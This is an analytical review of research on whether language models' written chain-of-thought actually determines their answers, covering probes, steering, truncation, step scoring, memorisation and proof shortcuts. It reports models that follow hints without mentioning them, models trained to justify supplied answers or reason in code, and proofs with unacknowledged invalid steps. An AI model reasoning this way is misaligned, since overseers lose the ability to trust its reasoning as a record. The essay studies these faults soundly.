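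The researchers also observe that the probe does worse on tasks where reasoning helps more. This is roughly true, but sports and logical deduction gained almost equally from reasoning, and the probe did much better on sports. The kind of work a task requires probably matters more than how much reasoning helps. To judge a sentence about a player, a model mainly has to recall which sport he plays, whereas putting three books in order takes several comparisons that depend on one another.

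### Making the model argue for the other answer

To test whether the direction w also influences the answer, the researchers added a multiple of it to the activations at every token after the prompt, a technique known as steering:

x′ = x + αw

A positive α pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative α pushes it towards "no". The control used equally strong pushes in random directions at right angles to w. Steering along w changed more answers than the control did for every model and task, most clearly in the two largest models. The control changed up to about half of the answers, as expected if any strong enough push makes a model guess between two options.

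In one run, the model had to judge a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi. Without steering, it stated a true premise and answered correctly. With steering at α = 8, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and gave the opposite answer. Cox and colleagues call this confabulation, because the model invents a premise that supports the answer. In other runs, the premises were true but the conclusion didn't follow, which they call non-entailment. One model wrote that limes are the cheapest fruit and then rejected the statement "Limes is the cheapest."

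Steering often damaged the reasoning as well as redirecting it, and most of the steered texts were less coherent than these examples. The researchers had GPT-5-mini classify a random sample of 200 wrong answers that steering produced. It found 47 confabulations, 40 cases of non-entailment and 108 texts with both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow. It judged the other five to be sound, presumably by mistake.

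The Messi run shows that a direction readable before the reasoning can shape what the model writes, but not that the written reasoning had no effect on the answer. The false premise may have led the model to its answer, since the sentence might well be plausible if Messi were a basketball player. Cases where the reasoning does not entail the answer are better evidence that the answer did not depend on the text. However, the researchers were still steering the model when it wrote its final answer, which could have changed the answer directly. They acknowledge this problem and suggest stopping the steering before the answer begins.

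The researchers also tested GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. The AUC exceeded 0.9 only for anachronisms, and steering changed barely more answers than the control did. The researchers suspect that such models rely more on what they write, though one model and one steering method provide limited evidence.

### Sums that the model works out as it writes

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, reached the opposite conclusion with arithmetic. A typical problem was

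A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?

Three examples in the prompt taught the models to write the solution in a fixed form, which here would be A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, B = 5, A = 1 + B, A = 1 + 5, A = 6. All values had one digit, and the models solved nearly every problem.

The researchers trained a separate probe for each token and layer on 10,000 problems and tested it on 2,000 others with different sums. They did this for nine models with 3 to 34 billion parameters.

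| Value | Best accuracy before the reasoning | Best accuracy during the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| B (one addition) | 28.9–67.4% | 95.4–100% |
| A (two additions) | 17.8–26.0% | 93.2–100% |

For five of the nine models, the accuracy for A before the reasoning was exactly 17.8%. That is probably the score from always guessing the most common answer, which would mean the probes found no trace of A. They did find B in a fair number of problems, so the models seem to have silently done part of the first addition but not yet the second. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probes could reliably read A only in the last equation, just before the model wrote it.

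Kudo and colleagues then tested cause and effect by copying activations from one problem to another. Suppose the model is solving A = 2 + B, B = 1 + 3, where the answer is 6. They would replace some of its activations with those from A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 4, where the answer is 7, and check whether the model now answered 7. They kept the written text fixed and replaced the activations for one equation at a time, in blocks of four layers. Replacing activations in the written steps often changed the final answer, especially in the latest equation that stated a value the model needed, while replacing those in the question had little effect.

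Together, the copying test and the probes make a good case that these models computed the answer as they wrote. The copying test alone is weaker evidence than it looks, because the text already contains 2 + 4 by the time the model answers, and even a model that had the answer in advance might get it from there. The probes suggest that these models did not have the answer in advance.

Kudo and colleagues' results differ from those of Cox and colleagues mostly because the tasks differ. Kudo and colleagues point out that a model can judge most sentences about sport from general knowledge, without written steps. Of Cox and colleagues' tasks, logical deduction is the most like Kudo and colleagues' arithmetic, and the early probe was weak there too. A yes-or-no answer is also easier to decode with a probe than a digit, because anything that makes a sentence seem odd already points towards "no".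 Across the two studies, the answer appears early when a single forward pass can supply it and late when the model needs several dependent steps.

The boundary between these cases moves as models improve. Claude Opus 4.5 has done a longer sum without writing out the steps, so it could probably work out A before it writes anything.

### Cutting the text short and inserting mistakes

The most common way to test whether an answer depended on the written steps doesn't require access to the model's activations. Lanham and colleagues introduced two versions of it in 2023, using a 175-billion-parameter model and eight multiple-choice tests. In the first, they cut off each chain of thought after each sentence in turn and asked the model for its answer. If the model gives its usual answer after the first of five sentences, the other four probably weren't needed.

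To summarise a test in one number, they plotted how often the answer matched the usual one against the share of the reasoning supplied, and took the area above the curve. A score of 0 means cutting the reasoning never changes the answer, and higher scores mean the answer depends more on it.

In the second version, another model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the original model continued from there. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the correct answer for the share of the population owning at least four is 7.2%. With 24% changed to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and it chose 4.67%. The mistake changed the model's answer, so the model was not ignoring the written steps.

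| Test | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Score for cutting | Score for mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Comparing a model's accuracy with and without written reasoning is a poor way to tell how much its answers depend on that reasoning. On LogiQA, reasoning raised the model's score by only one point, but cutting the reasoning often changed its answers. The reasoning must have corrected some answers and made nearly as many others wrong.

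The test that inserts mistakes can underestimate how much the answer depends on the written steps. The researchers judged at least 80% of the inserted mistakes plausible, so up to a fifth may not have been. The model can also correct a mistake in the reasoning it writes afterwards. Its answer then stays the same, even though the model used the written reasoning to reach it.

Larger models depended less on their written reasoning. On seven of the eight tests, writing out the reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter model. On made-up addition problems, models also depended less on their reasoning when they were larger or the sums were easier. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain this, since the problems had up to 16 numbers to add. The larger models could evidently do more of the adding without writing it out.

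### Scoring a single step

Zhao and colleagues wanted to know which steps in a long derivation matter. Their True Thinking Score compares a step with a slightly altered copy of itself, once after the original earlier steps and once after altered ones. Let y be the answer the model gave after its full reasoning, s the step and C the steps before it, and let s′ and C′ be the altered versions:

N = P(y | q, C, s) − P(y | q, C, s′)

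S = P(y | q, C′, s) − P(y | q, C′, s′)

score = ½ (|N| + |S|)

N measures whether the model needs the step when the earlier steps are intact. S measures whether the step can lead the model to the answer when the earlier steps are unreliable. To get each probability, the researchers stop the text after the step, add the words "The final result is" and record how likely the model is to give y next. They alter a step by adding a random nonzero integer between −3 and 3 to each number in it. If a step has no numbers, they delete it.

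The second line of the book problem, 960 ÷ 6 = 160, can serve as an example, using invented probabilities. When the first line is correct, the model gives 160 with probability 0.98 if the second line is intact and 0.38 if it is altered, so N is 0.60. When the first line is altered, the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.10, so S is 0.80. The second line's score is ½ (0.60 + 0.80) = 0.70, so the answer depends heavily on that line.

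At the other extreme is a real example from Nemotron3-Nano, in which the model simplified an expression to cot x and then wrote a line checking the result. Altering that line changed the probability of the answer by 6.4 × 10⁻¹² when it followed the original steps and by 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ when it followed altered ones. The score is therefore about 3 × 10⁻¹², which means the check had practically no influence on the answer.

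Zhao and colleagues applied the score to eleven open models with 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters. They label steps that score 0.005 or less as decorative. On MATH, nearly 60% of steps were decorative for Qwen3.6-35B and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. For the largest model, Kimi-K2.6, they report "over 30%" in one place and about 35% in another. High scores were rare; in an older 7-billion-parameter model working on AIME problems, only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3.

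To test whether the model needed the low-scoring steps, the researchers deleted them and gave the shortened text back to the model. Nemotron3-Super kept most of its accuracy on MATH without the lowest-scoring half of its steps, but its accuracy fell quickly when the researchers removed the highest-scoring ones. The model could therefore do without reading the low-scoring steps, but it may still have needed to write them, because the remaining steps may include results that the deleted ones helped to produce.

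Further training gives better evidence. After training on 300 shortened derivations, Nemotron3-Nano wrote an average of 488 tokens on MATH instead of 732 and still got 88% right. That is a cut of one third, not the 66% stated in the paper. The retrained model clearly didn't need the longer text, though it may have learned a different way of solving the problems.

### Why a step can score zero and still matter

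The score depends on an answer given immediately after the step. Early in a long derivation, the model may be unlikely to produce the answer, whichever version of the step it has read. Both probabilities are then close to zero, and so is their difference, even if everything that follows builds on that step. Zhao and colleagues found that later steps tend to score higher, which fits this explanation.

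A step can also score zero because the model can get the same result without it. The researchers never alter the question, so a model given an altered line can multiply 12 by 80 again. It may still have used the written 960 in the original run. Barez and colleagues made the same point with the square root of 144.

Altering the earlier steps is supposed to reduce this problem, but it doesn't always remove the other source of the answer. In the cot x example, the derivation before the check already ended in "cot x". The researchers change only numbers in earlier steps, so the altered derivation would still have ended in "cot x", and the model could have copied it from there. The check may well have been decorative, but because it came after a written derivation of the answer, its low score gives no reason to think that the model knew the answer at the start.

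Zhao and colleagues call their method a probe rather than a definitive oracle. Their percentages are best read as the share of steps that made no measurable difference to an immediate answer, which is a weaker claim than saying the model ignored a third of its reasoning.

### Models trained to justify a supplied answer

Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the true source of an ordinary model's answer, so nobody can check whether such tests give the right result. In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026), Liu, Williams-King and colleagues therefore trained models to misuse their reasoning in known ways. They started from OLMo-3-7B-Think and used three kinds of problem, including finding the largest island in a grid of ones and zeros. Another small model, Qwen3-4B, solved fewer than 20% of these problems without reasoning and more than 90% with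 it.

For the post-hoc version, the researchers put the correct answer in the prompt and trained the model on 5,000 examples to write a full derivation anyway. They trained a control model on the same derivations without the answer in the prompt. They also trained one model to write its reasoning in a code and another to write reasoning about an unrelated problem.

They tested all the models in three ways. Necessity compares the probability of the answer after the reasoning with its probability when the model may not reason at all. Paraphrasability rewords the reasoning, and substantivity replaces it with reasoning about something else. The formula for necessity is

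necessity = (log p₁ − log p₀) / −(log p₁ + log p₀)

where p₁ is the probability with reasoning and p₀ the probability without it. If p₁ is 0.9 and p₀ is 0.1, the result is 0.91. If the two are equal, it is 0.

The necessity measure detected the post-hoc model, whose score fell relative to the control model's as training went on. The other two measures, rewording and replacement, don't help here because the researchers could not predict how a post-hoc model would score on them. Rewording mainly detected the model that wrote in code, and replacement detected the one that wrote about unrelated problems.

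The success of the necessity test is weaker evidence than it seems, because the correct answer was still in the prompt when the researchers forbade reasoning. The test confirmed that the model could repeat an answer from its prompt, but not that it had ignored its own derivation in the runs where it wrote one. It would have been more revealing to supply a wrong answer along with a correct derivation, since the final answer would then show which one the model had followed.

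The formula is also misleading when the model is nearly certain of the answer with or without the reasoning, as it might be with a well-memorised answer. If p₁ is 0.999 and p₀ is 0.99, the reasoning adds less than one percentage point, but necessity is 0.82. A memorised answer could therefore appear to depend on the reasoning.

### Copying the last number

Tests that change the steps assume that the model uses the whole derivation. *The Readout Shortcut*, by a different Liu (2026), found that small models may use only one number in it. Liu tested three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters on problems from GSM8K. Liu changed parts of derivations that had led to correct answers, then had the model give its answer immediately after the changed text. The table shows how often two of the models still answered correctly.

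| Text before the answer | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 11% | 2% |
| Original derivation | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong intermediate numbers, correct answer left in place | 100% | 99% |
| Correct steps, wrong number in place of the answer | 8% | 8% |
| Correct steps, cut off before the answer | 40% | 18% |

The models copied the number at the end of the steps, so errors above a correct number did no harm. Correct steps above a wrong number didn't help either, even though Qwen found the answer 40% of the time when given the same steps without that number. The models also did this when they wrote freely. Their final answers matched the last number in their reasoning in 96% to 97% of all cases, and in more than 90% of the cases where the answer was wrong.

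Copying of this kind can make a test underestimate or overestimate how much the answer depended on the written steps. Suppose a researcher changes 960 to 940 in the book problem and leaves 160 at the end. A copying model still answers 160, so the steps seem to have no effect, although they are its only source for the answer. If the researcher changes 160 to 162 instead, the model answers 162. The derivation then seems essential, although the model did not use most of it.

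The wording of the last line can also affect how often a model copies a wrong answer. When Liu added a wrong number in the same position in every test, Qwen copied it 89% of the time after "the answer is", 77% after "actually it should be", 45% when the number appeared alone, and 21% after "Note:". Two studies could therefore disagree about how much a model depends on its reasoning only because they ended the altered text differently. The True Thinking Score may have a related problem. Its cue, "The final result is", comes directly after the step and could encourage a small model to copy whatever number the step ends with.

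The steps may still have helped when the model first wrote them. Qwen answered only 11% of these problems without reasoning, so it presumably needed the earlier lines to reach the final number. Liu studied how the model gets its answer from a finished text and makes no claim about how the model produced that text. The effect also weakens in larger models. Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters rejected a wrong final number at least 70% of the time, so copying is a less likely explanation for results from models as large as Kimi-K2.6.

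### When the test itself changes the answer

In 2025, Tutek and colleagues developed a method that makes a model unlearn one step of its reasoning. They train the model further to lower the probability of the important words in that step. If its direct answer then changes, they conclude that the model had been using the knowledge in that step. As with any test that interferes with a model, the answer can also change for reasons unrelated to the reasoning.

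In *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought*, Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure and added a control, in which the model unlearned an irrelevant sentence of similar length instead of a step. On four sets of questions, unlearning a step changed 36.3% of the answers of the 8-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-3, while unlearning an irrelevant sentence changed 22.1%. In one case, the model changed its answer to a question about which object refracts light after unlearning a sentence about how long something takes to decompose.

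If subtracting the control is a fair correction, at most 14 of the 36 percentage points can therefore be due to the content of the steps. The researchers are unsure whether it is fair, because some sentences may disturb a model more than others. The method counts a question as changed if unlearning any one of its steps changes the answer, so questions with longer derivations have more chances to be counted. The control figures rose with the number of steps too.

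Even replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis can have side effects. In the study by Cox and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B answered 89.0% of the sports questions correctly with reasoning and 77.8% when told to answer directly. Even if its direct answers were correct on every question it got wrong with reasoning, they must also have been correct on about 75% of the questions it got right with reasoning. Removing the reasoning should therefore have changed no more than about 25% of its correct answers, but the ellipsis changed 52%. The two conditions used different example solutions, and the model was probably reacting partly to the strange format.

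### Separating memory from an early answer

These experiments show that models can reach an answer early or keep it when the text changes, but none shows a model recalling a memorised answer while it writes. To judge the sentence about Iwo Jima, a model only needs to know roughly when the iPhone appeared. Cox and colleagues leave the role of memorisation to future work. Kudo and colleagues used random sums, so there was no answer to memorise. Many models have probably seen MATH problems in training, so memory could explain some of the low scores that Zhao and colleagues report, but so could silent calculation, repetition and the design of the score.

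Researchers could also use a reference set here, inserting the same kind of error into derivations for the original questions and for matched questions with new numbers. Suppose a model still answers 160 to an original question when the altered steps lead to 150, but follows the altered steps when the question has new numbers. If it can solve both versions equally well without writing any steps, memory is the most likely reason for the difference.

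Liu came fairly close to making this comparison. He found the same copying on GSM-Symbolic, where the numbers are new, as on the original GSM8K problems. When a wrong number followed the correct solution to an original problem, Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the right answer only 5% to 12% of the time. If it had memorised more of those answers than that, it did not use them when the text gave a different number.

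## When an unneeded derivation is harmless, useful or misleading

Whether a derivation that played no part in the answer does any harm depends on what its reader uses it for.

### A student who already knows the answer

The usual defence of such a derivation compares the model to a mathematics student who already knows the answer to a problem from last year's paper. Knowing the answer does not make her proof weaker. The same is true of a model's derivation if every step is correct and there are no gaps that the reader has to take on trust. The reader also has to check the steps, which takes seconds for two lines of arithmetic but may take an expert much longer for a page of competition mathematics. Readers are strongly tempted to skip this check when the final answer is correct.

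The comparison is too generous to the model in one respect. We assume that the student can multiply other numbers too, so her working is at least evidence that she can multiply. A model may have memorised the working along with the answer, as ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base apparently had for some GSM8K problems, and then even flawless working is poor evidence that it can multiply. An examiner who found out that the whole class had already seen the exam would set a new one, without calling the proofs false. Researchers do the same when they change the numbers in a benchmark.

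It also matters what the student does when she makes a mistake. If she writes 12 × 80 = 900 and relies on her working, she hands in 150, and anyone can find the error. If she relies on her memory, she may hand in 160 below working that leads to 150, or adjust the next line until it gives 160. The defence covers only correct working, and a student who knows the answer in advance can make a mistake without the wrong final answer that would help reveal it.

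### Text that helps a model remember

Reasoning text can also be necessary for an answer without deriving it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) studied single facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Nobody can deduce the club's name, and a model that has stored it may still fail to produce it when asked.

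The researchers tested storage and recall separately for 2,150 facts and 13 models. To test storage, they gave the model the original article up to the point where the missing name appears. The model then had to finish the sentence or answer a question about it, without any reasoning text. To test recall, they removed the article and asked four questions, two in each direction. In the Oasis example, two would ask for the club and two for the band. They sampled eight responses to every question and scored it as

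g = correct responses / (correct responses + incorrect responses)

A model counted as having stored a fact if g was above 0.5 on either storage task. It counted as knowing the fact only if g was above 0.5 on all four recall questions, which it answered both with and without reasoning text.

The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall a quarter to a third of them without reasoning text, but only 11% to 12% with it. In models trained to reason at length, reasoning text recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, and only 5% to 20% of the facts they had not stored.

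Calderon and colleagues conclude that the text mainly helps models find what they have stored. They concede that a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts it could have inferred it from, so the contrast alone doesn't rule out inference. Their better argument is that the questions leave almost nothing to infer. But the recall test is strict. A model that can name the club but not the band counts as not knowing the fact, so it could already produce some of the recovered facts in one direction. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones. When models could choose from a list, most did no worse on reverse questions than on direct ones, so a model may write down several candidates and then recognise the right one.

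In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified, a test of obscure facts, rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% with this filler. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so the extra tokens must have contributed something, as they did in Greenblatt's tests. But filler never helped as much as real reasoning, and its benefit shrank beyond about 2,000 tokens.

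The researchers then listed the facts the model had mentioned in its real reasoning. They deleted any statement that repeated the question or gave away the answer, and asked again with the list in the prompt and reasoning switched off. The short list recovered most of the gain from reasoning, measured as the chance that at least one of several attempts is right. The original texts consisted mostly of candidate answers, related facts and plans for web searches that the model could not carry out, and rarely contained logical steps.

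In a hypothetical example, a model asked where Oasis first played might write that the band came from Manchester and formed in the early 1990s. Neither statement implies that the answer is the Boardwalk club, but the model might not have named the club without writing them first. The right reasoning for recall is whatever helps the model retrieve the fact, and *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) adds that this reasoning doesn't have to be deductive or make sense to people.

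Such text would pass many of the tests for whether an answer depends on the written steps. If researchers cut the text short or replaced it, the answer would often change. They could reasonably conclude that the text affected the answer, but they would be wrong to conclude that the model had derived the answer from it.

Reasoning text is also an unreliable aid. Gekhman and colleagues checked the individual facts in the reasoning and found that texts containing invented facts were substantially more likely to end in a wrong answer. Writing out steps can interfere with recall, as it did when OLMo 2 capitalised book titles.

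### Right answers with broken proofs

A derivation with a faulty step can do more harm, because readers may believe the model has proved something. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) looked for such steps in solutions to problems from the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for American and Canadian undergraduates. They define an unfaithful illogical shortcut as a clearly invalid step that makes the answer easier to reach and that the model never acknowledges as invalid.

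One problem is to find every positive integer n for which there are positive integers a, b and c with 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ. Only n = 1 works. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found an example for n = 1 and tried a single pair of values for n = 2, which failed. It then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" had ruled out every n from 2 upwards, although its solution contains no such examination.

The researchers started from 326 problems and kept 215 whose answers are hard to guess. They discarded every solution with a wrong final answer, since a faulty step there is probably just a mistake. For the rest, a model picked out the steps the argument depended on, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered eight yes-or-no questions about each step. The questions included whether the step was an obviously invalid deduction, whether a later step withdrew it, and whether the model that wrote the solution admitted the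 fault. One researcher then read every flagged solution.

| Model | Trained to reason at length | Right answers out of 215 | With a confirmed shortcut | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | no | 69 | 13 | 18.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking mode | yes | 114 | 5 | 4.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | no | 81 | 3 | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | yes | 172 | 2 | 1.2% |
| Qwen 72B | no | 41 | 10 | 24.4% |
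| QwQ 32B Preview | yes | 115 | 1 | 0.9% |

For the last two models, the paper reports 8.7% (10 out of 115) and 2.4% (1 out of 41), but the two totals seem to be swapped. Either way, the models trained to reason at length took fewer shortcuts. All six models date from early 2025 or before.

Arcuschin and colleagues treat the rates as lower bounds. When they repeated the procedure with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, it flagged 9.9% to 43.1% of solutions, depending on the model. These higher figures apparently omit the human check, so the true rates remain uncertain.

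An invalid step does not prove that the model got its answer some other way, since people often reason badly and still reach the right answer. The researchers reply that the stronger models can recognise these faults. When asked in separate conversations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without its thinking mode called 17 of its 21 confirmed shortcuts illogical, but only 88 of about 1,240 other steps. This is good evidence that it can detect the errors, but a person who spots a mistake on rereading may still have made it in good faith.

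In one of their own examples, the faulty step may well have produced the answer. The problem asks for the sum of 2ᵃ/(3ᵇ5ᶜ) over all whole-number triples (a, b, c) that are the sides of a triangle. Claude began with the sum over all triples and gave 2 + 4 + 8 + … the value −2, although that series grows without limit. The total for all triples is then −2 × 1/2 × 1/4 = −1/4. If we go on to subtract the triples that make no triangle, using the same illegitimate rule, we get

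−1/4 + 4/3 − 3/14 − 5/84 = 17/21

which is the correct answer and the one Claude gave. If Claude calculated it like this, its proof was invalid but its text was an accurate record of what it did.

The researchers also considered whether contamination caused the shortcuts. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt ten problems from the December 2024 Putnam, held after the model's stated training cutoff, five times each. Claude judged its own solutions and flagged 17, of which a human reviewer confirmed 14. One of these was for the problem about 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ, where n = 1 is easy to guess after trying a few small numbers. Shortcuts can therefore occur without a memorised answer, unless the problems had leaked into the training data in some other way.

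This doesn't settle whether memory adds to the shortcuts on older problems. That would require comparing rates between old and new problems of equal difficulty. The paper has no usable rate for the new ones because it reports 91 correct solutions, when ten problems with five attempts each can give at most 50.

Another of their checks, which they ran for a different purpose, is better evidence about memorisation. They had Claude attempt the 13 problems with confirmed shortcuts twice more, and 17 of the 26 new solutions contained a shortcut. Only 5 of those 17 reached the right answer, compared with 8 of the 9 without a shortcut. If Claude had firmly memorised the answers, it should have got more than 5 of the 17 right, whatever reasoning it wrote first. The sample is small, but these figures fit guesses and half-finished arguments better than memorised answers.

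Memorisation is a more plausible explanation for a second kind of fault, in which a model makes an error and later corrects it without saying so. In a school problem, Raj has eaten 70 bananas and has twice as many left in his basket. GPT-4o called the number in the basket y, wrote the nonsensical y = 2 × y, and two steps later used the correct y = 2 × 70 = 140. Arcuschin and colleagues found such corrections in at most 0.12% of correct GSM8K solutions and in 0.4% to 2.1% of correct MATH solutions. They think contamination is probably the cause, because the questions are older than the models and because Claude and Gemini could recite details of old Putnam problems. This evidence shows only that the models had the opportunity to memorise the answers. GPT-4o could instead have got 140 by going back to the question.

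They also suspect that writing at length makes a model more likely to recall a memorised answer, because it produces related working before it has to answer. They have no evidence for this, but the results on factual recall make it plausible. If they are right, a test of direct answering would miss answers that a model recalls only after writing out the working. In those cases, the algebra would look like a proof but would actually be helping the model recall the answer.

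### Hints that have to be worked out

Researchers can make sure a model sees an answer by putting a hint in the prompt. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (Dhoot, 2026) uses this method to repeat an experiment that Emmons and colleagues had run only on Google's Gemini models. Dhoot tested 11 models from six families on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Each model was given 60 questions that it could normally answer, with hints that always pointed to a wrong option.

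A simple hint gives the option outright, for instance in a tag that looks like part of an answer key. A complex hint has to be worked out, such as "the correct answer is the letter (X + D) mod 4", with A = 0, B = 1 and so on. Here X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, and the hint points to C.

Dhoot measured how often a model chose the hinted option without mentioning the hint, and subtracted how often it chose that option with no hint. With simple hints, the difference ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, it was 5 points at most, and models that followed them generally wrote out the calculation. The experiment doesn't show whether models ignored complex hints because they couldn't work them out silently or because they were less inclined to follow them.

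In a further test with five types of hint, Dhoot measured how much each model needed written reasoning to decode them. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, for example, could multiply multi-digit numbers without written reasoning. Yet models that could have decoded a hint without writing out the steps usually wrote them out anyway. The share of cases in which a model followed a hint without mentioning it was at most 30% for every combination of model and hint, and it had little or no connection with how much the model needed written reasoning.

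Models might use memorised answers without mentioning them, as they do simple hints, because neither requires any calculation, but the analogy is weak in several places. The hint is in the prompt, where the model can quote it, whereas a model may be unable to tell that an answer came from memory. The hint is also wrong and competes with an answer that the model could find by itself. A memorised answer is usually right and agrees with a correct derivation, so the model can follow both, and the text need not conceal or distort anything.

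A closer test would be to train a model on many copies of the book problem with the wrong answer, 150, and no working, and then let it write freely. If it wrote 960 ÷ 6 = 160 and answered 160, it would have followed the derivation rather than the memorised answer. If it answered 150, the preceding lines would show whether it had contradicted its own working or changed the arithmetic to reach 150.

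### Crediting scores and trusting records

Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that logically follow from one another. A benchmark that marks only final answers doesn't check whether the steps follow or whether they led to the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on the 215 Putnam problems would fall from 32.1% to 26.0% if its 13 confirmed shortcuts no longer counted as solutions. The lower score is the fairer comparison with human competitors, who have to hand in proofs.

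Marking the steps as well would remove the broken proofs but not the memorised ones, because a model that recites a correct solution gets full marks either way. To credit a score as ability, a developer has to show that the model scores similarly on new problems of the same difficulty. The quality of the old derivations can't substitute for that test. However, a model that solves new problems silently and then writes out steps it didn't need should still get credit for solving them.

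A higher score with reasoning switched on does not prove that the model reasoned its way to the extra correct answers. On a test of facts, most of the gain may come from better recall. A developer who reports that written reasoning improved a model's results should therefore say which kind of question showed the improvement.

Someone who wants to use a derivation as a record of how a model reached its answer, for example to find out why it recommended one drug over another, needs evidence from outside the text. Arcuschin and colleagues advise using reasoning text to discount unreliable answers rather than to certify good ones. If the last line doesn't follow from the steps, the reader has reason to doubt the answer or the explanation of it.
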